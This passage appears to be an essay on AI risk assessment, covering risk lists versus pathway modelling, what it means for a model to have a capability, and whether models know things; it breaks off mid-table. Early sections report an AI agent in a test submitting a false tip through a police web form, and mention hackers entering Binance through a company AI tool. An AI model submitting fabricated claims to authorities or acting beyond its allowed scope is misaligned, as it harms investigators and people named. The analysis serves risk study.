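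NIST's list covers the Binance case fairly well, because its entry on information security includes attacks on AI systems as well as attacks that use them. The list covers only part of the false tip. A developer checking for confabulation might ask a model 1,000 questions and count the invented answers, but that test wouldn't measure how often the model would send a made-up claim to the police, which requires an agent with a browser.

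Lists can also lose entries for political reasons, even when the underlying dangers haven't changed. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan recommended removing references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from NIST's main AI risk framework, which the 12-risk profile accompanies.

The false tip is a small example of what can happen when a list has a gap. Anthropic's instructions prohibited Claude from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive. These prohibitions were sensible, but they didn't cover ordinary forms, and the model submitted one. Sorting tests into categories may also have delayed the discovery. According to Novaknown, Anthropic began reviewing old test records in July, starting with cybersecurity tests, and reached the "lower-risk" ones, including this test, last.

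Still, a rule that told developers to assess all serious risks without naming any would be hard to enforce. A developer could assess only the risks on which its model did well, and a regulator would have trouble proving that the developer had left anything out. If the rule names cyber offence, the regulator can ask for the test results and compare them with another company's. A short compulsory list combined with a duty to look for other risks seems better than either alone, provided that someone outside the company checks that search.

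Another approach is to regulate how developers look for risks. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) examine the procedures organisations use to plan for, identify, analyse, evaluate and reduce risks, and deliberately avoid starting from a fixed set of risks. They divide the unsolved problems into those that lack scientific consensus, those where AI practice conflicts with established risk management, and those where people agree on what to do but haven't done it properly.

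The false tip looks mostly like a failure to apply accepted practice. Established safety standards already call for developers to define a system's boundaries and operating environment, and a random selection of live websites is hardly a defined environment. A developer that followed this practice might have prevented the tip without considering murder inquiries in particular. Ziosi and colleagues also warn that an area with few listed problems may be poorly understood rather than well developed. The same caution applies to the small number of cyberattacks in the incident database.

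### Following the path from hazard to harm

The main alternative to sorting risks into categories is to trace how each one could lead to harm. Chin calls this risk pathway modelling. The analyst first identifies a hazard, an event and a consequence. For weapons of mass destruction, the hazard is a model with relevant capabilities, the event is the release of a dangerous agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. The analyst then adds the other conditions the harm requires, such as a malicious person, and draws the steps as a flowchart.

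Chin treats the model's capabilities as the hazard because they are dual-use. The biological skills that could help an attacker could also help medical research. Chin also prefers "risk modelling" to the more common "threat modelling", since a threat implies an attacker and some AI risks have none. In the case of the false tip, for example, no one was attacking the police.

Several steps led to the tip. Anthropic gave an agent access to live websites, the agent came across a police page, its instructions allowed it to submit a form, and it wrote something false. The tip would then have had to get past the spam filter and the staff who vet tips. Different people could have stopped the process at different points, and only some of them worked at Anthropic.

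A pathway also lets us assign a probability to each step. Suppose the spam filter stops 90% of such tips and the staff reject 90% of the rest, so that 1 in 100 reaches a detective. If the model had filled in a plausible name and telephone number, the filter might have stopped only half, and 5 in 100 would reach a detective. The danger would be five times as great, but the entity, intent, timing, domain and setting would be the same. The true increase could be larger, because the more convincing tip might also be more likely to persuade the staff.

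For the Binance theft, a pathway would continue after the hackers had taken the money, because they still had to convert the stolen currency into something they could spend. Greig reports that the FBI published a list of their addresses and urged other exchanges to block transactions from them. Blocking these transactions could reduce the harm considerably, but nobody would think of it from the label "attack on an AI system", because it has nothing to do with AI.

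Pathways also have a weakness, because an analyst has to think of them. There are far too many possible sequences of events to draw them all, so analysts usually start from a list of categories. Chin chose six broad types of risk from existing literature before drawing any pathways, and picked three of them because leading developers already test for the relevant capabilities. If those developers have overlooked a danger, a method that starts from their tests may overlook it too.

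Chin regards categories and pathways as complementary, which seems right. The people who work on them also overlap, since Chin and Slattery both helped write *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*. But the choice of categories affects which pathways people find. An analyst who started from "people using AI to carry out cyberattacks" would probably imagine hackers with a powerful model, and might never consider that hackers could get in through a company's own AI tool. Starting from "attacks on AI systems" would lead more directly to what happened at Binance.

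## What does it mean to say that an AI system can do something?

A risk pathway often begins with a model that can do something dangerous, but the word "can" is ambiguous. If a system succeeds at a task in 20% of independent tries, it has about an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries, but only about a one in ten million chance of succeeding all ten times. A journalist who watches one success will report that the system can do the task, while a manager who needs it to work every day will say that it can't, and both are using the word correctly.

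The same 20% could also describe a very different system. Suppose the task comes in ten versions, and the system always succeeds at two and always fails at the other eight. Ten tries at any one version will produce either ten successes or none. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking tasks for AI agents, warns that a record of repeated success gives the probability of future success only if the tries are independent and the task and set-up stay the same.

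In practice, there is a large gap between doing a task sometimes and doing it every time. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran AI agents through 507 simulated business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim, 20 times each. A try counted as a success only if the agent made all the required changes to the records and no others. Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model, succeeded in 51.7% of its tries. It completed 89.4% of the tasks at least once, but only 10.9% of them in all 20 tries.

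Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of its attempts and completed 47.5% of the tasks all 20 times. If its chance of success had been 66.5% on every task, it would have completed only about 0.03% of them all 20 times. The average therefore combines many tasks the model could do reliably with others at which it usually failed.

*Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) illustrates the problem with imaginary results for ten tasks, each tried four times. One model completes six tasks on every try and never completes the other four, so its success rate is 60%. A second model has the same success rate, but it completes nine of the tasks on some tries and none on every try. An employer could leave the first model to do its six tasks unsupervised. The second might be useful for nine tasks, but only if somebody could tell its successful attempts from its failed ones.

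Researchers don't agree on the vocabulary for capability claims. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) uses "capability" for the chance of at least one success in several tries and "reliability" for the chance that every try succeeds. For an agent that rebooks a flight correctly 70% of the time, capability over three tries is about 97% and reliability is about 34%. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) also uses "capability" for at-least-once success, but contrasts it with "accuracy", the success rate on a single try. It counts a question as within a model's range if the single-try success rate exceeds a small threshold, typically between 0.1% and 1%. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) treats a task as practically impossible for a model if that rate is below about 2.3%. A model that succeeds in 2% of its tries can therefore do the task by the second paper's standard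 but not by the third's.

### From one success to an ability

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) draw on a long-standing philosophical debate about what "can" means for people to define when a model is able to do a task. Their running example is whether Kevin can distinguish Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. The simplest test would be to hand him one vase and credit him with the ability if he judged it correctly. Harding and Sharadin identify three faults in this test and derive a requirement for a better account from each.

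The most obvious fault is that Kevin may have guessed. Harding and Sharadin show why this matters for models by imagining one, UNIFORM, that ignores its input and picks every token (a word or part of a word) at random. UNIFORM has some chance of producing any answer a real language model could. If its vocabulary had 100,000 tokens, it would write a given ten-token sentence about once in $10^{50}$ tries. Almost nobody would conclude that UNIFORM can write the sentence, so an account of ability must require **reliability**.

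Counting a single success in many tries as a capability has the same problem when answers are easy to guess. Someone who guesses at random on a question with four options has a 99.7% chance of being right at least once in 20 tries. Harding and Sharadin don't say how reliable a model must be, because the threshold depends on the task. For example, a model that produces hate speech in just one set of circumstances may be cause for concern.

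A single failure is weak evidence too. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats a failed test item as an observation, not yet a diagnosis, because the wording may have been ambiguous or the scoring software may have misread the answer. It defines a capability as a stable pattern of results across groups of similar items.

### Competence and performance

Kevin might also fail because the room is dark. He still has the ability in the dark, so an account of ability must separate **competence**, the underlying ability, from performance, what he shows on a given occasion. The linguist Noam Chomsky drew this distinction in 1965, and the psychologist Chaz Firestone argued in 2020 that comparisons between people and machines should respect it.

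Some language models miscount the letters in "strawberry". *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) points out that a model may receive the word as three tokens, such as "str", "aw" and "berry", without direct access to the letters. The mistake is then more like poor eyesight than poor arithmetic. Anyone who needs letters counted should still use something else, but the mistake is weak evidence that the model can't count.

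Psychologists use false-belief tests to check whether a child understands that other people can be wrong. In one version, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the child has to say where Sally will look. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a child may fail such a test because she doesn't understand the question. Similarly, a language model not trained to follow instructions may be unable to answer in the required format, yet assign a higher probability to the correct ending of the story than to the wrong one. Comparisons between people and models can also be unfair because human participants often get instructions and practice rounds, while the model gets neither.

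Models' results vary considerably with how people prompt them, and a prompt that suits one model may not suit another. Harding and Sharadin therefore think a fair comparison can use different conditions for different models. They would test each model under the conditions in which it does best, much as an optician gives people different glasses before asking them to read the chart. This is reasonable for comparing abilities, but a customer who will use one standard prompt for everything would learn more from a comparison that also used one.

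A natural definition is that a model can do a task if there are some conditions under which it reliably succeeds. This requires reliability but allows for failure under bad conditions. Harding and Sharadin think most people who work on machine learning use roughly this definition, but argue that it is still too broad.

### Right answers by coincidence

The third requirement is **non-coincidence**. Kevin might judge every vase correctly because he has memorised the labels, or because he sorts the vases by condition and the forgeries in this collection happen to be the battered ones. He would succeed reliably with these vases, but in the first case he would fail when somebody brought him an unfamiliar vase, and in the second when somebody brought him a forgery in good condition.

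Harding and Sharadin give an example from arithmetic. Suppose a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, then asks for the sum of 23 and 34. The model answers 57, which is correct, but it has only followed the instruction. The answer would also be correct by accident if the user had asked for a random number between 50 and 60 and the model happened to pick 57.

Coincidences of this kind have misled researchers. BERT, an early language model, scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. Much of its success came from crude rules, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises, and its scores fell when researchers wrote examples for which those rules gave the wrong answer. Another team found that GPT-4 had memorised much of a standard dataset for testing whether a model can tell causes from effects.

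Harding and Sharadin's solution is a **conditional analysis**. On this analysis, a model can do a task when there are some background conditions in which, reliably across examples of the task, the model succeeds if the best explanation of its output is that it is directed at the task.

Under this definition, a model can do something, roughly, when it would reliably succeed if it tried. "Trying" is shorthand for producing output directed at a task, and it doesn't assume that models have intentions. To meet the reliability requirement, the model must succeed across many examples of the task. It needs to do so under only one suitable set of conditions, which separates competence from performance. The "if" clause rules out coincidental success, because a model that repeats 57 on request isn't trying to add.

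### Testing whether a model is trying

Harding and Sharadin propose a test, using only a model's behaviour, for whether it is trying to do a task. An evaluator makes some changes to the input that are relevant to the task and some that are not. If the model is trying to do the task, its output should change after the relevant changes and stay the same after the irrelevant ones. For 23 + 34, replacing 23 with 24 is a relevant change, and writing "plus" instead of the symbol is an irrelevant one.

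| What the model is doing | 23 + 34 | 24 + 34 | 23 plus 34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding correctly | 57 | 58 | 57 |
| Repeating 57 as instructed | 57 | 57 | 57 |
| Picking a random number from 50 to 60 | 57, by luck | Any number from 50 to 60 | Any number from 50 to 60 |
| Adding, but always 10 too high | 67 | 68 | 67 |
| Multiplying | 782 | 816 | 782 |

The model that repeats 57 fails the test because its answer stays the same after the relevant change. The model that picks at random will usually fail because its answer changes when only the wording does. It has a 1 in 11 chance of picking 57 again after one rewording, so a single rewording isn't quite enough to rule it out, but its chance of picking 57 after every one of five rewordings is about 1 in 160,000. The model that is always 10 too high correctly passes, because it is attempting addition even though it gets the wrong answer.

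The model in the last row multiplies, but it also responds to the change of number and not to the change of wording, so these two changes would class it as trying to add. Harding and Sharadin suggest looking for changes that distinguish the two explanations. For example, the evaluator could replace 23 + 34 with 24 + 33. A model that adds will still answer 57, but one that multiplies will change its answer from 782 to 792. The evaluator therefore has to think of the rival explanation before testing for it, which is easy for arithmetic but harder for something like giving medical advice.

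The full evaluation has five steps:

1. Decide what counts as doing the task, and collect many examples of it.
2. Choose several sets of background conditions, such as different prompts, and carry out steps 3 and 4 under each set.
3. Give the model every example and record its outputs.
4. Use a test chosen in advance to decide which outputs were attempts at the task, and discard the others.
5. Conclude that the model has the ability if, under at least one set of conditions, it reliably succeeds when it tries. Otherwise, conclude that it lacks the ability.

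Discarding outputs can make a big difference. Suppose two models each fix 20 of 100 software bugs. One attempts all 100 and fails at 80. The other refuses 75 requests, attempts 25 and fixes 20 of them. The second model succeeds in 80% of its attempts and the first in 20%, so under the protocol, only the second would probably count as able to fix bugs.

The evidence about the second model is also weaker, because it comes from only 25 attempts. If those were a random sample, a 95% confidence interval for its success rate would run from about 59% to 93%. They may not be, since the model might have refused the hardest requests. Harding and Sharadin advise caution about any model that tries only on a narrow range of examples.

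### Limits of the conditional analysis

Step 4 can also discard genuine failures. Suppose a model adds small numbers correctly but guesses at large ones. Its guesses will change when the wording changes, so the test will class them as non-attempts and discard them. Only the correct answers will be left, and the model will seem to add perfectly. A teacher would say that it had tried the large sums and got them wrong. Harding and Sharadin's warning about narrow ranges helps here, but only if the evaluator checks which examples were discarded. It would be sensible to report the score before and after discarding, along with the share of outputs discarded.

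Showing that a model lacks an ability is harder than showing that it has one. Under the definition, one set of suitable conditions is enough to establish an ability, and no evaluator can try every set. Even under one set of conditions, 130 failures in a row are compatible with a success rate as high as about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. "The model can't do this" usually means that nobody has yet found a way to make it succeed.

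Harding and Sharadin acknowledge limits to their test. It is of little use when any change to the input is relevant, as may be true of translation, where even small wording changes can affect the correct answer. It also can't distinguish between two abilities that would always produce the same behaviour, such as genuine understanding of language and perfect sensitivity to which words occur together. They suggest that researchers may need to look inside the model to see what it is computing.

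Researchers disagree about how much it would help to look beyond behaviour. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) supports doing so, because very different systems can produce the same outputs. It proposes building systems that obviously don't think but match a model's results, to show that the results alone prove little about human-like cognition. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that current methods of looking inside models for beliefs and intentions are too fragile to settle such questions.

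Someone assessing risks can often leave open the dispute over whether a model understands what it does. If a model writes a working computer virus, the virus does the same damage whether or not the model understood the code. The assessor does need to distinguish a model that has memorised one virus from one that can write new ones, because the first is much less dangerous. This is a difference in behaviour, so the assessor can test for it by asking for something that wasn't in the training data.

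The analysis also has trouble with a model that never tries. Developers often train models on people's ratings of their answers, which makes the models less likely to produce, for example, hate speech. Harding and Sharadin argue that this training usually leaves the ability in place, since unusual prompts or a little further training can bring the behaviour back. But suppose the training worked so well that no prompt could ever make the model try. It might still be true that the model would produce hate speech if it tried, yet it seems wrong to say that it can. To fix this, they suggest that the analysis could also require the model to have some realistic chance of doing something that would lead to success.

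Researchers use "propensity" for what a model tends to do, as opposed to what it is able to do. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, point out that more ability generally helps with a task, whereas a propensity can be too strong or too weak. In their example, a model chooses between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The options are worth $10, $15 and $5 on average. A model that is too cautious will take the $10 and a reckless one will gamble on the $500, even if both can calculate the averages.

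Romero-Alvarado and colleagues pushed six families of models towards or away from propensities such as risk aversion. They predicted the models' success better from capabilities and propensities together than from either alone. A statement about what a model can do is therefore not enough to predict what it will do. Harding and Sharadin suggest that evaluators who care about behaviour in practice should also report how often the model tries to do the task.

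Later work has taken up the conditional analysis. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) uses it to define what an evaluation is meant to detect. *Just aware enough* (2026), a paper on assessing awareness in artificial systems, adopts all three requirements. Neither paper gives a figure for how often a model must succeed to count as reliable, so whether a 20% success rate under the best known conditions is enough remains a matter of judgement.

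### The model, the system or the user

"GPT-5 can do this" may be a claim about the bare model, about a product built on it, or about a person who uses the product. Harding and Sharadin define a language model narrowly, as a mathematical function that takes a list of tokens and returns a score for every token that could come next. They treat the software that turns text into tokens and the procedure that picks the next token from the scores as background conditions. A model in this sense can't write even a sentence on its own, so every claim about what it can do assumes some surrounding software.

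Harding and Sharadin regard the boundary between a model and its surroundings as mostly a matter of convention. If evaluators keep some feature the same in every test, they may as well count it as part of the model. It is still useful to say where the boundary is, because a model and the system containing it can have different capabilities. Harding and Sharadin imagine a filter that blocks every harmful output before the user sees it. The model and filter together can't produce harmful text, but the model still can. They compare this to wrapping a vase in thick padding, which stops people from breaking that vase but doesn't affect their general ability to break vases.

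Real filters are imperfect. Suppose a model writes a working piece of malicious software in 30% of its attempts, and a filter blocks 95% of the working programs. The system as a whole then delivers a working program in 1.5% of attempts, but a criminal who makes 100 independent attempts has a 78% chance of getting at least one. Whether the software is likely to be produced therefore depends on whether the claim is about one attempt by the model alone, one attempt with the filter in place, or a criminal's repeated attempts.

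The criminal's skill matters too. Harding and Sharadin note that inexperienced programmers might be able to use a model to create malicious software that the model couldn't create by itself, but they leave claims about what users can do with a model for another paper. Testing such claims requires an uplift trial.

The choice of subject depends on the decision. A company about to publish a model's parameters should ask what the bare model can do, because anyone who downloads it can leave out the filter. A company that sells access through its own website can reasonably ask what the system can do, provided the filter stays on. A police force mainly wants to know what criminals can now do that they couldn't do before.

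Where people will use a system also matters. An auctioneer who sells only vases that Kevin has memorised can safely employ him to spot forgeries, even though Kevin lacks the general ability. Harding and Sharadin would say that he has an ability specific to that auction house. Similarly, a model that has memorised a company's 500 standard questions may be able to answer that company's customers as long as they ask only those questions.

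### Scores and abilities

The conditional analysis gives a yes or no answer, but people often want to know how able a system is. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, distinguishes performance-oriented evaluation, which measures how well a system does on a particular test, from capability-oriented evaluation, which tries to estimate the underlying ability that explains the result. Burden says this idea of ability broadly matches Harding and Sharadin's.

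Burden's example is a system that finds its way through mazes. A performance-oriented report would give the percentage of test mazes it solved. Suppose it solves 95% of small mazes and 10% of large ones. It would score 78% on a test with 80 small mazes and 20 large ones, but the same system would score 27% on a test with 20 small and 80 large. A capability-oriented report might instead give the largest maze that the system can reliably solve. That figure wouldn't depend on the mix of mazes, and it would help someone predict how the system would do on a maze that wasn't in the test.

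This kind of evaluation is more difficult because the evaluator has to know what makes a maze hard, which might be its size, the number of dead ends or something no human would notice. Burden asks what we should say about a chess computer that beat the world champion but lost to an amateur. A single number for "chess ability" would predict its results badly, because it would have difficulty with different opponents than people do.

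Researchers can also name an ability that doesn't exist, since nobody can observe something like "maze-solving ability" directly. Burden replies that science includes many useful things nobody observes directly, such as gravity, and that the main reason to accept a supposed ability is that it helps predict results in new cases.

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) applied this approach. They used GPT-4o to rate 16,108 test questions on 18 scales, which measure demands such as logical reasoning or knowledge of the natural sciences. Each scale runs from 0 to a top category of 5 or above. They defined a model's ability on a scale as the level of demand at which it has a 50% chance of success.

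Llama-3.1-405B, a model released in 2024, answered 62% of the questions that mainly demanded natural science, and its estimated ability on the natural science scale was 4.3. Zhou and colleagues calculated that repeating the hardest questions hundreds of times in the test would lower its score to below 40%. Its estimated ability would stay at 4.3, because the model would do no worse at any given level of difficulty.

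A common formula for the relation between ability and success, which Romero-Alvarado and colleagues also use, is

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's ability, $b$ is the question's difficulty, and $a$ sets how quickly the probability of success falls as questions get harder. When $b$ equals $\theta$, the probability of success is 50%. If $a$ were 1, a model with an ability of 4.3 would succeed on about 79% of questions at level 3 and 33% of those at level 5.

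"Can" is still ambiguous, because the 50% threshold is a choice. With the same formula, the model has a 90% chance of success only up to about level 2.1. Someone who needs dependable answers should therefore use a much lower level than someone who can check each answer and discard the bad ones. Burden's maze report uses a stricter standard, since it gives the largest maze that the system can reliably solve.

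The method seems to predict results. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, an article about the project, reports that it was about 88% accurate in predicting whether models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B would succeed on unfamiliar tasks, better than traditional methods. The article also says that the same model can score above 90% on one test of "reasoning" and below 15% on another because the second is much more demanding. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) presents this as resolving a long dispute about whether AI can reason. It probably resolves part of the dispute, but some critics were also asking whether models get the right answers by reasoning or by coincidence, and a difficulty scale doesn't settle that.

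Estimates of ability also depend on assumptions about how abilities produce answers. Jo and Wilson (2025) argue in *Position* that every test score rests on such assumptions, usually unstated. A simple average assumes that every question is equally informative. Another approach treats ability as a set of separate skills, so that answering 3 + 4 − 1 takes both addition and subtraction, and a wrong answer doesn't show which is missing. It also allows for the possibility that a test-taker with both skills slips or that one who lacks a skill guesses correctly.

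Most of these theories were developed for people, and they assume that errors are random and cancel out over many questions. Jo and Wilson argue that AI systems' errors are often systematic, because the wording of a question or the surrounding text can push results consistently in one direction. Suppose a model succeeds 80% of the time across the natural ways of asking a question, but only 60% of the time with the wording on the test. Asking it 1,000 times with that wording would give a precise estimate of 60%. To get closer to 80%, the evaluator would have to vary the wording.

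## What does it mean to say that an AI system knows something?

In everyday English, knowledge claims and ability claims overlap. "She knows how to swim" means almost the same as "she can swim", whereas "she knows that Paris is the capital of France" is a claim that she knows a fact. "The model knows chemistry" could mean that the model has the facts, or that it can also use them. A written examination is a fair test of the first but covers only part of the second.

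### Knowing that and knowing how

In *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1945), the philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued against the idea that acting intelligently means first considering the right facts or rules and then following them. In one of his examples, a strong chess player teaches a weak opponent every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The opponent may be able to recite them all and still play badly, because he doesn't see which maxim suits the position. Another maxim about when to use the others wouldn't help, since he would have to apply that one too, and so on without end. Ryle concluded that knowing how to do something can't be reduced to knowing facts, however many.

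He also argued that knowing a fact takes some know-how. Suppose someone has memorised a table of road distances and can recite that Henley is 24 miles from Oxford, but can't work out how far Nettlebed is from Oxford when told that it is on the same road, 5 miles before Henley. Ryle thought we would say that such a person no longer knows the distance. He called this the "museum-possession" of knowledge, as opposed to "workshop-possession", in which people can use what they know to solve other problems.

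Most philosophers accepted that the two kinds of knowledge are distinct until about 2001, when Stanley and Williamson revived the opposing view, intellectualism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How*, a simple version holds that knowing how to swim is knowing that some particular method is a way to swim. Intellectualists reply to the chess argument that people often use a fact without first considering it. Someone leaving a room turns the doorknob because they know that this opens the door, but they don't have to think about that fact first, so no endless chain begins.

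On the simple version, someone can know the relevant fact and still lack the ability. A swimming instructor can point at a swimmer and truthfully tell a pupil, "That is a way you could swim too." The pupil now knows the fact but still can't swim. Many intellectualists answer that the pupil must grasp the fact in a practical way, and critics object that this is just know-how under another name. One attempt to define a practical grasp compares it to a computer program, which breaks a task into steps that the machine can already carry out. On this account, anyone who had such knowledge would also have the ability.

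Philosophers haven't settled the dispute, but neither side thinks reciting facts is enough for know-how. A model's perfect score on questions about laboratory technique is therefore weak evidence that it knows how to run an experiment.

### Knowledge defined by tasks

In *From task structures to world models*, Yildirim and Paul (2023) credit a language model with "instrumental knowledge" if it gives relevant and approximately true answers to a suitably wide range of prompts. They contrast this with the "worldly knowledge" that people have when they draw on a world model, a mental representation that preserves the structure of real things and their causes. Translation may need little worldly knowledge, because a system could learn how words and paragraphs in Portuguese correspond to those in English without representing much about the objects they describe.

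Yildirim and Paul asked GPT-4, then a leading model, whether it is easier to balance a ball on a box or a box on a ball. It correctly chose the ball on the box in all ten tries. When they replaced the words with "sphere" and "cube", it answered wrongly in eight of ten. The change of words wouldn't affect a person who imagines the objects. The model may instead have compared how plausible the phrases were as text, which works less well for rarer phrases. One pair of questions to one old model proves little about language models in general, but it shows how a paraphrase can reveal what a correct answer depended on.

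Learning to predict text can produce something like a world model, at least when the world is as small as a board game. Researchers trained a language model on move sequences from random games of Othello, in which players capture each other's discs on an 8×8 board. The model received only the moves, yet the researchers could work out from its internal activity which squares were black, white or empty. When they altered this internal record of the board, the model's predicted moves changed to match the altered board.

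Yildirim and Paul warn that this took more than a million training examples for a very simple world, and that most of reality doesn't divide neatly into squares. Another team compared how language models represent colours with how people perceive them, and found a correlation of only about 0.2. Yildirim and Paul therefore expect worldly knowledge to come in degrees, and most models to have only part of it for most subjects, though a rough version is enough for many tasks.

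Goddu, Noë and Thompson, in *LLMs don’t know anything*, reject even this. They argue that a map doesn't know the way home and an abacus isn't clever at arithmetic; the people who make and use these tools have the knowledge. They say the same is true of language models, which perform our tasks and have no tasks of their own. They also object to the word "instrumental", which psychologists normally use for what people and animals learn from the effects of their own actions.

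Goddu and colleagues' best argument is about causes. They argue that no amount of prediction could give a system the idea of making something happen, which people acquire by acting. Suppose someone sees coloured lights on a wall, repeating in the order green, yellow, red. The viewer can soon predict the next colour, but may still have no idea that the light comes from a traffic signal outside, or that it would stop without the signal.

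The comparison with maps is weaker for today's agents than it was for chatbots. An agent can change a line of code, run the program, see it fail and try a different change, which is at least a form of learning from the effects of its actions. Goddu and colleagues could reply that the user still supplies the purpose, but working for someone else's purposes doesn't rule out knowledge, since an accountant who adds up other people's bills knows arithmetic.

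The point about causes is more useful because it suggests a test. An evaluator can ask the system what would happen if someone covered the traffic signal. Training data contains many descriptions of traffic lights, so a fair test would need an unfamiliar device, preferably one the system can experiment on.

In *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff criticise people who dismiss language models as "just" predictors of the next token without specifying what the models lack. Goddu and colleagues do specify that models lack agency and an understanding of causes. But the traffic-light example is far too weak to support their conclusion that models know nothing at all, because a child can know that Paris is the capital of France without knowing what made it the capital.

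### Tacit knowledge

Two systems can give the same answers for different reasons. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, considers what happens inside the model. Some older AI programs had explicit knowledge, meaning that they kept sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France" in a database where an engineer could read them. At the other extreme, a system merely conforms to a rule if its outputs happen to fit it. An image classifier that labels every cat and dog correctly may conform to both "pointy ears mean cat" and "slit pupils mean cat", so conformity doesn't show which rule, if either, it uses.

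Tacit knowledge, as the philosopher Martin Davies defined it in 1990, lies between the two. Nobody can simply read the rule off the system, but the rule corresponds to a real cause of what the system does. (People who study laboratory work often use "tacit knowledge" differently, for hands-on skill that is hard to put into writing.) Davies set three conditions, which Budding illustrates with a network that names the city where a landmark stands:

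- **Semantic description.** The system's inputs and outputs must represent something. "The Eiffel Tower is located in" and "Paris" both do.
- **Causal systematicity.** When several inputs depend on the same fact, a common mechanism inside the system must produce the answers. A network that had memorised each sentence about the Eiffel Tower separately would fail this condition, even if it got them all right.
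- **Syntactic structure.** Inputs about the same fact must share some physical property that leads the system to process them with that mechanism, such as a pattern of activity that appears whenever a sentence mentions the Eiffel Tower.

Davies thought typical neural networks failed the third condition because their pattern for a word changes with its context. The pattern for "coffee" in "a cup of coffee" differs slightly from the one in "drinking coffee". Budding proposes a weaker condition, that inputs with similar meanings have similar patterns. Language models meet it because they represent related words by similar lists of numbers.

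The weaker condition is reasonable only if similar patterns set off the same mechanism. Budding's main evidence comes from experiments in which Kevin Meng and colleagues edited facts inside GPT-J, an early language model. They corrupted the model's internal activity until it gave a wrong answer, restored the activity piece by piece to find which parts brought the right answer back, and then overwrote the fact at that location. If the model had memorised each sentence separately, the edit should have changed only one of them. If paraphrases shared a mechanism, they should have changed too, while unrelated facts stayed the same.

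The results were mostly consistent with a common mechanism. Budding reports that after a model was edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Berlin, its output described people passing the Brandenburg Gate on their way to the tower. But some edits did not carry over to paraphrases, and some affected unrelated facts. Another team later found that edits elsewhere in the network worked about as well, so the original method may not have located the fact.

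Budding calls the evidence preliminary and leaves open whether tacit knowledge counts as knowledge. Someone could reasonably say that knowing the capital of France requires some concept of a country and of a capital, and a system could meet Davies's conditions without having either. But meeting them gives a reason to expect the system's answers about one fact to be right or wrong together, which behaviour on a single question doesn't.

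### When the word fits

Murray Shanahan, an AI researcher at Imperial College London, focuses more on how people use the word "knows". In *Talking about Large Language Models*, he imagines that Alice asks which country lies south of Rwanda. Her friend Bob and a simple chatbot both answer "Burundi". Bob understands that Alice wants to know, and he could look it up, argue about it and change his mind. The model inside the chatbot calculates which words are likely to come next.

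Shanahan argues that knowing that "Burundi" is the likely next word isn't the same as knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. After "Twinkle, twinkle", the likely next word is "little", but there is no fact about the world to know. He accepts saying that a model "encodes" or "contains" knowledge, as an encyclopedia does. He also accepts loose talk if it misleads no one. For example, people say "my phone thinks we are in the car park" without expecting the phone to reconsider. But chatbots are so convincing that listeners may take such talk about them literally.

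Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, denies that he meant language models can never have beliefs, as some readers had understood him. He asks when words like "belief" are appropriate, and thinks they become more so as a system gains ways of finding things out. He ranks the bare model lowest, because it does nothing until someone builds a system around it. Simple chatbots come next, followed by systems that can process images, retrieve web pages or run code, and then by robots. He thinks "belief" fits best when, for example, someone goes to see whether a pot is full of water and what they say depends on what they find.

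Many current agents can do a version of this by opening a file, running a test and revising an earlier answer. By Shanahan's standard, "knows" is less misleading for them than it was for the chatbots of 2022, though the word then applies to the whole system. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) treats each capacity as a separate question. Evidence that a system has something like memory, for example, doesn't show that it understands what it retrieves.

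Another option is to judge a system's outputs and leave its mental states aside. DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, takes this functional view. If a chatbot answers "Your package arrives Tuesday", the sentence works as an assertion whatever is going on inside the model, so we can ask whether the system had grounds for it. Without access to tracking data, it had none, even if the package does arrive on Tuesday.

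This approach reveals a problem that accuracy figures don't show. Suppose a model gives 50 answers, each with an internal confidence of 70%, and 35 are right. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated, but if every answer reads "The answer is X", the user gets 15 wrong answers with no warning. DeVilling would have the system assert an answer plainly only when its confidence is high, and otherwise express its doubt.

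What counts as good enough grounds is disputed. In *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, Hila (2024) accepts that models can transmit information reliably, but holds that only justification based on reflection produces knowledge. On this view, a system that was right 999 times in 1,000 would still know nothing unless it could assess the reasons for its answers or the reliability of its sources. This standard is demanding, because it would also exclude much of what people are ordinarily said to know, such as the capital of France, which few have ever checked their sources for.

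*The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) traces such disputes to deep disagreements about the nature of language and cognition. An assessor can't wait for philosophers to resolve these disagreements, and the functional view doesn't require it. It is a good way to audit statements one at a time, but it gives little guidance about a question that nobody has asked yet.

### What the claim about Paris predicts

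Suppose a model answers "Paris" when someone asks it for the capital of France. "The model answers this question correctly" predicts what will happen if someone asks the same question again. "The model knows that Paris is the capital of France" predicts much more:

| Prediction | Example | What a failure might mean |
|---|---|---|
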